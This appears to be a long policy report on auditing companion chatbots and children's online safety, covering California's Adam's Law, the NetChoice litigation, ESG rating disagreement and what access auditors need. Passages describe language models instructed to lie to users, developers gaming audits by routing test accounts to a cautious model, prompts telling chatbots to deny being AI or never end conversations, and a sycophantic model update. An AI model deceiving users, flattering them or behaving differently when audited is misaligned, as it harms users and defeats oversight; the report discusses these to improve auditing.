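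The ICO evaluates its own work, but its *Children's code strategy interim impact review* (2025) describes the strategy's purpose as getting the industry to conform with the code, which is a narrower aim than improving children's lives. Howse (2026) reports in *More scrutiny for platforms under UK privacy watchdog's work to guard children* that further findings are due this winter.

This is not a reason to dismiss the code. Hiding a child's location from strangers is worth doing even if average life satisfaction stays the same, because it prevents a rare, severe harm of the kind that trials are bad at detecting. The code is weaker on everyday wellbeing, because a more private app doesn't necessarily make children happier.

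Researchers could test some of this cheaply. X now shows adverts to people once they turn 18, so a researcher could survey users in the weeks just before and after their 18th birthday. People don't change much in a few weeks, so a sudden jump in mood or in time spent on the app would probably come from the change in how X treats them. The birthday itself might cheer people up, though, and the results would apply only to 18-year-olds, not to younger users such as 13-year-olds.

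### California's code and the First Amendment

California's legislature unanimously passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. Like the UK code, it required impact assessments and protective defaults. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech. A district court blocked the whole law in 2023.

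The state appealed, and in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the block on the impact assessments.

The first was that the requirement compelled speech. Companies had to give the government their opinion on how their products might harm children, and the First Amendment protects the right not to speak. California replied that the reports would stay confidential. The judges answered that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government will read what a company is required to write.

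The second was that the law turned companies into censors. A company had to consider whether its design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, then make a timed plan to reduce or remove the risk before children could use the service. The state said companies could do this without judging content, since the law was about managing data. But in the state's own example, a student who researches eating disorders for a school project might then see more material on the subject, and a company can't assess that risk without deciding whether the material is harmful.

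The judges objected to impact assessments that made companies report on children's exposure to speech the state disliked. They indicated that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

The case returned to the same judges, who ruled differently on different parts of the law in the Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), published in March. They lifted the block on the law as a whole and on its age estimation rule because NetChoice had challenged both in all their applications at once without producing the evidence needed to show what those applications were. The judges did not rule that either is constitutional.

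The judges continued to block limits on how companies may use children's data and a ban on certain manipulative designs. These provisions barred companies from doing things "materially detrimental" to a child's physical health, mental health or "well-being". The judges found the phrase too vague because it could cover anything from financial exploitation to sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings. A company with millions of young users could also be liable if a single child reacted badly.

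"Best interests of children" failed too, although the same idea is central to the UK code. A judge in a custody case applies it to one child with a detailed record, but a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might open the app.

The case is now back in the district court, and the impact assessments remain blocked. According to the law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026), rules on age estimation, privacy defaults and notices for children could take effect from April 2. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), cautioned that NetChoice might renew its challenge and noted that the state agreed to delay enforcement the last time NetChoice did so.

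Supporters of the code think legislators can fix it. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, suggests in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that they remove the vague words and keep the rules. It adds that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already avoid those words. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting the code for Common Sense Media, notes in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the same court upheld California's law on addictive social media in September 2025. EPIC and Johnson both have a side in the dispute, but the court's reasoning does leave room for a clearer law.

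### What a law can make a company report

The court objected that "well-being" was vague, and vague criteria also fail auditing standards. If a legal duty is that vague, a company can't tell whether it has complied, and an auditor doesn't know what to test.

A law that made companies report on their users' wellbeing would therefore need to name the measure. Compare two duties a legislature might impose on the maker of a companion app:

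- "Assess whether the product is detrimental to the well-being of children."
- "Each March, give the three-item loneliness questionnaire to a random sample of 2,000 users aged 13 to 17, and publish the average score and the response rate."

The second would be easier to defend because the company would have to report a number, without judging any content or giving an opinion about what harms children. US courts have also tended to be more lenient about factual, uncontroversial disclosures. But requiring the number still compels speech, so a court would review it.

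The company could also fairly object that lonely teenagers may be more likely to download a companion app, so publishing a high loneliness score beside the product's name could suggest an effect that nobody has shown. A better law would require a comparison group, or at least a plain statement that the score doesn't measure the product's effect. That statement would also be compelled speech, but courts should find it harder to object to one that is obviously true.

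These limits apply to governments, so a company can hire an auditor to check its own slogan, and an insurer can refuse to buy an unaudited app, without raising a First Amendment problem.

### What Adam's Law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It covers anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in California. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that the definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably includes some general chatbots as well as companion apps. An operator that keeps children out must check ages and publicly describe how it does so, but avoids most of the other duties.

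The text on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets out this timetable for everyone else:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, protective defaults, crisis protocols and published child safety policies become compulsory |
| January 1, 2028 | Companies must have tested whether children and parents can find and use the safety features |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first audit of chatbots already on the market |
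| Every two years after the first audit | Another audit |
| January 1, 2032 | The exemption for companies with under $500 million in annual revenue ends |

A company must assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it or substantially changing it. The law lists the harms to consider, including foreseeable physical or financial harm and severe, foreseeable psychological harm to "a reasonable child". The "reasonable child" standard addresses one of the Ninth Circuit's worries, since harm to a single unusually sensitive child wouldn't put a company in breach. The company must describe how it tested for each harm and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why. This rule is sensible because a company can easily train a model on public test cases.

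The chatbot's long-term memory and push notifications are off by default for children. Sessions end after an hour, and a child's total time on one company's companion chatbots is limited to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, though the memory rule is looser for users of 16 and over. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have feelings, discouraging breaks, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot may not attempt to diagnose or treat a child unless the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

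Some of these rules will be hard to audit. An auditor can easily check whether a session ends after an hour, but two graders looking for "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" could disagree about half the replies they read. A company might also argue that this phrase is as vague as the ones the Ninth Circuit rejected.

Adam's Law defines a dark pattern as a design choice with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". California's design code uses almost the same definition but adds wording about wellbeing. The court objected to that wording, which Adam's Law doesn't include.

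Because the definition depends on effects, an auditor could test whether a design meets it. Suppose 100 parents try to set a shorter daily limit on the company's settings page, and another 100 use a plainer version. If 45 succeed on the first and 85 on the second, the company's design is clearly making the task harder. But the law bans dark patterns only in the features and controls it requires. A chatbot that tells a child every night how much it will miss her may impair her autonomy more than any settings page. The auditor would have to assess such messages under the conduct rules.

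The auditor reports on whether the company "has established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law. The company must provide all the documentation the auditor reasonably needs, but it can restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The law doesn't expressly give the auditor access to users' conversations or the right to run experiments.

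The company also needs a new audit before a substantial change, but only if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives the company a lot of control over when an audit happens. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it launched its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, so an assessment based on its tests at the time might well have found no increase in risk.

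Within 30 business days of receiving the audit report, the company sends a summary to the state's Attorney General, who can ask for the full report if there is cause. The company may redact trade secrets, and the Attorney General must keep the report confidential. The company also posts a high-level summary for parents on its website within 90 days. Because the company writes this summary, parents may have trouble telling whether the audit found problems.

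Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children could owe $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm from certain violations can also sue.

The revenue exemption applies only to audits, so small companies still have to do the risk assessments and set the defaults. But it probably exempts most specialised companion apps from audits until 2032, including some whose whole business is emotional attachment. The first audits will mostly cover large companies whose chatbots people use for many other things.

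### Which audit rules apply

Legislators wrote two versions of the audit section. Which one applies depends on another bill, AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors.

Adam's Law has two versions of its audit rules, and which one applies depends on AB 1405. Under the first, the lead auditor would have to certify the results under penalty of perjury, and the company could not make payment depend on them. The second has neither rule and applies if AB 1405 became law and took effect by January 1, 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, the day before he signed Adam's Law, and California laws normally take effect the following January, so the second version should apply. The legislature's digest of Adam's Law still mentions the perjury rule, which is likely to confuse people.

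AB 1405 has its own safeguards. Auditors must register with the state and sign a statement that they followed its rules, according to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't check their own work, look for a job with the company during the audit, or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A bonus for a clean report would probably break that last rule, but the explicit ban in the unused version would have been clearer. Auditors must also describe the limits of their work, including any evidence they couldn't get.

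The state has until January 1, 2029 to open the registry, and the first audits are due by the same date. The independence rules apply only to registered auditors, so a company could hire an auditor in 2028 who isn't subject to them. Adam's Law still calls for an "independent third-party auditor", and professional accountants would have to follow their own code.

The registry also won't help much with claims like "helps you thrive". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the law covers audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks a marketing slogan at the company's request wouldn't need to register. A second law signed the same day, SB 813, creates a framework for organisations that assess AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*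 (2026).

OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned of a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to the financial audits that businesses rely on. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because there are no agreed objective standards for judging AI auditors.

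Bennett has a point. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and none are available for many of the conduct rules in Adam's Law. But standards for financial audits developed partly because auditors had to carry out audits. Waiting for agreed standards before requiring any audits could delay them for a long time.

### What legislators took out

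Earlier versions of Adam's Law were stricter about audits.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | Every two years |
| Who sets the standards for auditors | The Attorney General, by January 2028 | AB 1405 and existing professional standards |
| Who can read the reports | The Attorney General, other state authorities and qualified researchers | The Attorney General, for cause |

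Researchers studying child safety could have read the reports under confidentiality agreements, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The Attorney General's rules would have covered areas including auditors' ethics, eligibility and procedures, according to another of the Legislature's analyses. The changes came after business groups complained. A coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce called the duties too prescriptive and burdensome, and another group said they would cost startups too much, according to the California Assembly. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a research and advocacy centre at the University of San Diego, said a companion bill didn't go far enough.

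Moving from one year to two probably matters less than it seems, since a chatbot can change several times in either period. Losing the researchers matters more, because with reports on many companies they could have checked whether children do better on products that pass audits. No single auditor can answer that question, and without an answer nobody knows how much a child benefits from using a product that passed.

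The earlier definition of manipulative design also covered anything likely to impair a reasonable child's or parent's autonomy. The signed version requires a substantial effect, which is harder to prove before a product has any users.

### Do process audits help children?

Adam's Law requires process audits, which test whether a company has the right policies and follows them. A company could honestly pass one and still fail an outcome audit, which would test whether children fare better.

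An auditor could inspect the settings, sample some accounts and correctly report that the two-hour daily limit works. But each company counts only the time spent on its own chatbots. A lonely 14-year-old who reaches the limit on one company's app might spend two more hours on another's, call a friend or lie awake, and the audit would not show which of these happened.

There are still good reasons to start with process audits. They are feasible because the documents exist or the law can require them, and auditors don't have to recruit thousands of children and wait a year. They are also easier to enforce, because a prosecutor can prove that a company left notifications on, but proving that notifications made a particular child unhappy would be very difficult. Process audits can also happen earlier, since companies assess risks before release, while an outcome study can only start once children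 are using the product.

Judging companies on outcomes might also lead them to push unhappy teenagers off their apps, because that would be the easiest way to avoid a regulator's penalties for having unhappy users. A process audit gives companies less reason to do this, because they can pass while serving children who are already struggling.

The case against process audits is that they encourage organisations to comply only on paper. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, so organisations learn to build systems that are easy to audit.

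Adam's Law is vulnerable to this problem. A company must alert a linked parent or connect a child to a crisis line when it "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. Suppose 1,000 children are in that situation and the company's software flags 200. If the company acts on all 200, its records will look perfect because the other 800 won't appear in them. Tests by outsiders, like those of ChatGPT's parental alerts, could reveal such failures, but an auditor who only reads documents would probably miss them.

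Some promising medical procedures have had disappointing results. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery at eight hospitals fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after staff started using a safety checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to report whether they used one, and nearly all said they did. But in 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found that deaths after surgery there had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps staff ticked the boxes without changing how they worked, or perhaps the first study, which had no comparison group, overestimated the benefit. Either way, an auditor checking the forms would have passed almost every hospital.

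Process audits can still be useful, but many parents will assume a pass means much more than it does. If a company advertises an "independently audited" chatbot, it will be describing its procedures accurately, but many parents will take the phrase as a promise about how the chatbot will affect their child.

A process audit could also require a company to measure outcomes. Adam's Law already takes a small step toward this by requiring the auditor to document tests of whether the company's safeguards work. An auditor could report that the company had tested whether break reminders appear but not whether children then take breaks. A stricter law would require the company to run the second test, and the auditor would check that the company followed a plan written in advance.

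The law requires companies to promote parental controls through reminders and tutorials, which creates an opportunity for a randomised study. A company could send the first tutorial to a random half of parents in September and the other half in January, then survey the children's sleep and loneliness in December. The difference between the two groups would show whether promoting the controls helped. Because many parents would ignore the message, the study might need tens of thousands of families, and parents would have to agree to the survey. The large companies that face the first audits could probably find that many.

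## What do disputes over ESG ratings show?

Auditors and raters who examine the same chatbot may disagree about it. Investors have long had this problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which score companies on matters such as pollution, treatment of staff and board independence. One rater can place a company in its top tenth while another places it below average.

### How raters build a rating, and who pays

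The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* defines an ESG rating as an opinion or score based on an established method and a defined ranking system. The rating can cover a company's ESG record, its exposure to ESG risks or its impact on the world. The first raters appeared in the 1980s and served specialised investors, including religious ones. Financial data companies such as MSCI, Moody's and S&P Global later bought many of them. Investors usually pay for ESG ratings, but some raters charge the companies they rate, as credit rating agencies do.

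An ESG rater chooses which subjects to cover, picks indicators for each, and combines the results using weights. These choices vary widely among raters. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) obtained the underlying data from six leading raters and found that one used 38 indicators and another 282.

### How much the raters disagree

Six ESG raters (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) all rated the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The raters agreed more about companies' environmental records (0.53) than about social matters (0.42) or governance (0.30).

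Berg and colleagues give a correlation of 0.99 for credit ratings, which they calculated for illustration by converting letter grades from a 1998 study into numbers. The exact figure therefore matters less than how far it exceeds the correlation for ESG ratings. Credit raters all try to predict whether a borrower will default, whereas ESG raters first have to decide what good performance means.

MIT Sloan reported another figure, an average correlation of 0.61, from an early draft that compared only five raters and left out MSCI. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) counted more than 140 raters worldwide as of 2022 and described their disagreement as still significant. It also reports, from a 2018 newspaper article, that one ESG rating explains only 13% of the variation in another, compared with nearly 82% for credit ratings. Those percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.36 and 0.91, but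 they are too old to show whether agreement has improved since.

### Where the disagreement comes from

To find out why ratings differ, Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices, and estimated the weight each rater gave each category. They then compared the raters in pairs. They classed differences due to categories that only one rater covered as scope. For the categories both covered, they applied the same weights to both raters' scores and classed the differences that remained as measurement. They attributed the rest to differences in the raters' weights.

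| Source of disagreement | Share | Example from ESG | Equivalent for a companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | One rater asks users whether they feel in control, another tests whether they can cut down |
| Scope | 38% | Only one rater looks at lobbying | Only one rater looks at time spent with friends |
| Weights | 6% | One rater cares more about labour practices than another does | One rater cares more about loneliness than another does |

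The exact split between measurement, scope and weights depends on the raters and the method. MSCI also scores how relevant each issue is to a company, which no other rater does, so comparisons with MSCI show unusually large differences in scope. In the ten pairs without MSCI, measurement accounts for an average of about 67% of the disagreement, scope for 23% and weights for 10%. An alternative method made scope as important as measurement, but weights still played a minor role.

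Some of the measurement differences are hard to excuse. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board is a matter of public record, yet raters' scores on this question had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, companies that scored higher with Sustainalytics tended to score lower with Moody's.

Part of the problem is a halo effect, in which a rater's overall view of a company influences its scores in separate categories. A company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with the same rater in others. After accounting for the company and the category, this effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Berg and colleagues suggest it may arise because each analyst rates a whole company and comes to see it as good or bad. It may also come from scoring rules, since some raters won't give a good score on any question a company leaves unanswered.

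The same thing could happen with chatbots. A reviewer who is impressed by an app's crisis alerts may be more forgiving when it flatters users. A rater could reduce this risk by having one person grade flattery in every app and another grade crisis responses, with neither seeing the other's scores.

### Why more disclosure may not help

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that greater ESG disclosure led to greater disagreement among raters, though more information might be expected to reduce it. Controversial companies might publish more, but the result held for changes within the same companies and when disclosure became compulsory.

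Raters may disagree more when they have more information because they have more to interpret. Suppose OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had shown ten million break reminders in a week. One rater might take this as evidence of a working safeguard, and another as evidence that ten million sessions had gone on too long. This doesn't justify secrecy, since raters who know very little may agree only because they are all making the same guess.

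The published version of *Why is corporate virtue in the eye of the beholder?* adds that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies. This suggests that raters of AI products would agree more easily on whether a company has a policy against encouraging dependence than on whether its users have become dependent. Publishing more information won't resolve disagreement about dependence unless companies also measure it the same way.

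### Ratings that changed after the fact

A rating can also change years after the period it describes. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, downloaded Refinitiv's scores for 2011 to 2017 twice, in September 2018 and September 2020. Between the two downloads, Refinitiv changed its method and recalculated old scores with it. The median score was 18% lower in the second download, and the top tenths of the two versions overlapped by only 70%.

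Refinitiv had announced that change, but the researchers also found unannounced ones. When they compared two downloads made six weeks apart in early 2021, 86% of the historical scores had changed, although Refinitiv had altered the raw data for only 6% of companies. Some of these changes may be innocent, because Refinitiv ranks companies against one another, so correcting one company's data can slightly change the scores of many others.

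The changes after the new method are more troubling because they made the ratings look better at predicting share prices. Companies with higher environmental and social scores went on to earn significantly higher returns in the rewritten data, but not in the original data. The researchers argue that Refinitiv had an incentive to strengthen this link because investors like ratings that predict returns, but they don't prove that this was the motive. The new method could also have strengthened the link without any such motive, because it gave companies zero instead of half marks for some information they didn't report, and companies that report more may have had better returns.

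A wellbeing rater that sold its ratings to insurers would face a similar temptation. It could adjust its method until the apps with high scores were those whose users had made fewer insurance claims, then present the revised scores as if they had predicted this. To let outsiders check for such revisions, it should keep every score as first published, along with the date, the method and the version of the app.

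### Two apps and two winners

Suppose two companion apps have gone through the same trial. A rater scores each app's effects on loneliness and autonomy from −5 to +5, with positive scores meaning users are better off. App A greatly relieves loneliness but makes users less able to manage without the app. App B helps a little with both.

| | Loneliness | Autonomy | Total with 70% on loneliness, 30% on autonomy | Total with 30% on loneliness, 70% on autonomy |
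|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A | +4 | −2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| App B | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

App A's first total is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−2) = 2.2, so a rater who cares mostly about loneliness would rank it first. A rater who cares mostly about autonomy would rank App B first, and the apps tie if loneliness and autonomy are weighted equally. Neither rater has made a mistake, since a housebound widower might reasonably choose App A and the parent of a 14-year-old App B.

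A difference in scope could have the same effect. A rater who ignored autonomy would prefer App A by 4 to 1, while one who looked only at autonomy would prefer App B by 1 to −2.

Raters who agree on scope and weights can still pick different winners if they measure the same thing differently. Suppose App A's −2 for autonomy comes from testing whether users can cut down when they try. Another rater asks users whether they feel in control, and App A gets +1. With 70% of the weight still on autonomy, App A now wins 1.9 to 1. Which measure is right depends on what the company means by "control" in its claim, so the raters should settle that before they compare results.

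Weights may matter more for companion apps than they do for ESG. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explained 75% of the variation in overall ESG ratings, which suggests that companies that score well in one category tend to score well in others. Changing the weights makes little difference when scores are correlated in this way. But the warmth that makes a companion app comforting may also make it hard to leave. Such an app could score well on comfort and badly on ease of leaving, so its overall rating would depend heavily on the weight given to each.

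### Rating shopping and conflicts of interest

Disagreement lets companies practise rating shopping, which means approaching several raters and using the most favourable result. Suppose six raters score every company, their scores follow a bell curve, and every pair of raters has a correlation of 0.54. If the scores were unrelated, the best of six would be 1.27 standard deviations above average. Because they partly agree, the advantage is smaller:

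> 1.27 × √(1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.86 standard deviations

An average company that published only its best ESG score would typically appear ahead of about 80% of companies. If the correlation between raters' scores were 0.99, as it is for credit ratings, it would appear ahead of only about 55%.

*Aggregate Confusion* concludes that rating shopping isn't a problem for ESG ratings, because investors pay for them. That seems too optimistic, since some companies pay for their own ratings, and a company can advertise a flattering rating whoever paid for it. Wellbeing ratings would probably be more vulnerable, because few users would pay for them and app makers have the most to gain. Wysa, for instance, could respond to Common Sense Media's harsh rating by paying for another from a rater that looks only at adults' moods. Both ratings might be accurate, but a parent who saw only the second would be badly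 misinformed. A rater could discourage this by requiring its clients to list every wellbeing rating they had commissioned, including any they left unpublished.

Having buyers pay the rater removes one conflict of interest but can create others. An insurer, for example, might favour a rater that cared about claims costs and ignored users' autonomy. Ownership can also affect ratings. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner cite a 2020 study by Tang and colleagues, which found that MSCI gave higher ESG scores to companies connected to it through institutional shareholders.

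### What the EU requires of ESG raters

The EU's regulation has applied since July 2, 2026. ESG raters operating in the EU generally need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which can inspect and fine them. Larger raters already operating there had until early November to apply, and small ones can register under lighter rules for up to three years.

Raters must publish their methods, the limits of their data and how they charge. They must also say whether a rating assesses the risks a company faces, the company's effects on the world, or both. They must review their methods at least once a year and, for five years, keep records that would allow someone to reproduce a rating. Before rating a company for the first time, they must give it at least two working days' notice so it can point out factual errors.

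Other rules deal with conflicts of interest. A rater can't also sell consulting services or audit companies' financial statements. Analysts can't negotiate fees with the companies they rate, and they can't rate a company whose shares they own directly.

The regulation also requires raters to give separate environmental, social and governance ratings. A rater may combine them into one score if it publishes the weights. This is useful, but *Aggregate Confusion* found that weights were the smallest source of disagreement. Measurement was a larger source, and the EU requires raters to explain their methods but deliberately lets them choose which ones to use. It argues that investors have different needs and that a variety of methods encourages competition. Two authorised raters can therefore still reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

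We don't yet know whether the rules will improve ratings, and the European Commission has until January 2029 to evaluate them. Britain is moving more slowly and will require ESG rating providers to be authorised from June 29, 2028 (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation*).

The EU regulation covers ratings of companies, public bodies and financial products, so it wouldn't apply to a rating of a chatbot. A similar law for wellbeing ratings would need different exemptions. The EU exempts labels that don't disclose a rating, as well as ratings that nonprofits publish free of charge for non-commercial purposes. Copying those exemptions could exclude both a "wellbeing approved" badge and Common Sense Media's ratings, the forms parents are most likely to see.

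### How well does the comparison hold?

Berg (2025), in a later summary of the research, argues that ESG ratings will keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. A rating of "overall wellbeing" would have the same problem. But a claim that lonely adults will score lower on a named questionnaire after twelve weeks has a measurable outcome, and two auditors who ran the same trial should get similar answers. An auditor can also run a new experiment, while ESG raters mostly rely on what companies report. The ESG disputes are therefore a strong reason not to grade apps on wellbeing in general, but a much weaker reason not to audit a specific claim.

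Raters could also try to end the disagreement with one standard method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. They think the existing ratings, though noisy, still contain useful information. Chatbot makers could game a standard measure too, but raters need some measure in common. If every rater used at least one shared loneliness questionnaire alongside its own measures, readers could see whether the raters disagreed about the facts or about what mattered.

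This is also the main argument for publishing separate scores instead of a single seal. If one rater gives App A +4 for loneliness and another gives it −1 on the same questionnaire, at least one has probably made an error, and someone should investigate. If the raters agree on every score but prefer different apps, they have different values, and more testing won't settle their disagreement. Buyers can't tell from a single seal which of these has happened. With 70% of the weight on loneliness and a pass mark of 1, both apps would earn the seal, and buyers wouldn't learn that App A makes people more dependent.

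The argument for a seal is that people will use it. A school district comparing a dozen apps may not have anyone who can interpret ten scores for each, and a parent has even less time to do so. With separate scores, companies can also advertise only the best one. App A's maker could put "+4 for loneliness" on its home page and leave out the rest.

Buyers could have both if raters published every score and let large buyers set their own pass marks. A school district might refuse any app with a negative autonomy score, which would rule out App A however well it scored on loneliness. That rule is also a value judgement, but the district would be making it openly and for its own students. The housebound widower could see the same scores and still choose App A.

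## What access would an auditor need, and what would keep the auditor independent?

A school district that sets its own pass mark still has to decide whether to trust the scores. That decision should depend on what the auditor could see and whether the company could have changed the report.

### Matching access to claims

| Claim | Example | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | "Parents get alerts" | Test accounts, and the company's logs for those accounts |
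| Conduct | "Doesn't encourage dependence" | Many repeated queries, the system prompt, a log of every version and a sample of real conversations |
| Aim | "Our goal isn't to hold your attention" | Training objectives, launch criteria, managers' targets and results of internal experiments |
| Outcome | "Makes people less lonely" | A randomised holdout group, surveys linked to usage logs and records of users who left |

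Test accounts are enough to show that a feature doesn't work. To find out why, the auditor also needs the company's logs, as in the dispute over ChatGPT's parental alerts.

To check claims about conduct, an auditor needs the version log as much as the queries. Without it, an auditor who gets warmer replies in May than in March can't tell whether the company changed the chatbot. The auditor should also read the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined leaked or published system prompts from 88 commercial AI products. In 34 of them, at least one instruction worked against users' interests, such as never admitting to being an AI.

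One prompt presented the AI as a friend and told it to "never end or suggest ending the conversation". The reviewers classed this as a grey area because some users may want that. But a company that gave its chatbot this instruction could hardly claim to discourage dependence. A tester who couldn't see the prompt might notice that conversations ran long, but wouldn't learn that the company had asked for it. Reading the prompt isn't enough by itself, because a model may not follow its instructions.

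To check a claim about a company's aims, the auditor should choose which launch decisions to examine. Suppose a company released 200 updates in a year, ten of them because they increased time spent. An auditor who examines 40 updates chosen at random has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of those ten, but if the company chooses the 40, it could leave out all ten.

For an outcome claim, linking survey answers to usage logs shows, for instance, whether the people who became less lonely ever opened the app.

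Audits with deeper access cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a limited audit of an AI system, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one using extensive internal documents and staff interviews might cost $1 million or more. Those figures are for safety audits of leading AI developers. Checking one claim by a wellness app could cost less, but it would still be a noticeable expense for a small company.

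### What looking inside the model adds

Auditors and companies often argue about how much access an auditor should have to a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the value of this access with the value of computing power and data (the number of queries or conversations available to the auditor).

The researchers simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. The models they audited process information in a series of layers, and the numbers inside the hidden layers contain more information than the final answer. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the answer. Higher levels added the model's confidence, then the last hidden layer, then earlier layers. The researchers tried many combinations of access, data and probe size, and ran each one 64 times.

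| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect whether the developer reported the model's answer to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, including to the layer closest to the input |
| Detect whether a chatbot's reply is a lie | Four language models | Access to one hidden layer |

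More queries cut the average error in estimating the fairness gap by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large, while more access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone.

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's query but runs the model on a similar query that gets the opposite answer, then reports that answer as the reply to the original. The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the model's confidence raised the score by an average of 0.08. The last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05.

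The auditor needs access to the model's internal numbers because the false answer is a real answer to another query, so nothing about it looks wrong. The layer closest to the input probably carries traces of what the developer fed into the model, and the auditor can check whether those traces match the query. A cheating developer would have to fake all these numbers consistently, which is much harder than changing a no to a yes.

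The researchers tested lie detection on conversations in which language models had been instructed to deceive the user about simple facts. Giving a probe access to one hidden layer raised its score by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data made up for some of the missing access. Probes with 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for probes with one hidden layer and only 100 conversations. Probes with one hidden layer and 3,000 conversations scored 0.98.

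But the probes had mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds they weren't trained on, and on one kind it was close to chance. An auditor couldn't assume that a lie detector trained on factual questions would work on an AI companion that tells a user it missed him.

Goyal and colleagues chose three tasks as illustrations, and the classifiers in the first two were tiny, so the exact numbers won't carry over to ChatGPT. The bigger limitation for wellbeing is that all three tasks examine the model rather than its users. An auditor with complete access to Replika's hidden layers still couldn't tell whether its users see more of their friends. To check a claim about outcomes, the auditor needs more users and a comparison group, which extra queries and computing power can't replace.

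By analogy with the result on false answers, a company that reports only that "average loneliness fell by 0.3 points" is giving the auditor the equivalent of a bare yes or no. To catch a company that had substituted the scores of happier users, the auditor would need records from earlier in the process, such as the list of everyone invited, the raw answers with their dates, and the code that calculated the average. A company could similarly cheat on conduct claims by recognising the auditor's test accounts and sending their messages to a more cautious model. Records of which model answered which account would help reveal this.

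### A companion whose memory didn't work

Users can't check some of the things a companion chatbot tells them about itself, even after weeks of conversation. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a chatbot they had built and run on Slack for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita stored facts about each user, patterns in each user's behaviour, and notes on how Lita itself was changing. In the stores for patterns and self-notes, an observation was supposed to count for more each time it was repeated.

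The researchers compared Lita's descriptions of itself with users' ratings, the logs and the source code, and found that only the store of facts had worked as designed. To find repeated observations in the other two stores, the program split each note into words at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. The notes were in Japanese, which doesn't normally put spaces between words, so the program treated each note as one long word and never found a match.

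Lita wrote 586 notes in these two stores, and the program reinforced none of them. The program also discarded 73.6% of its observations about users because space was limited. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the person who talked to Lita most, and 10 of 15 about the person who talked to Lita least.

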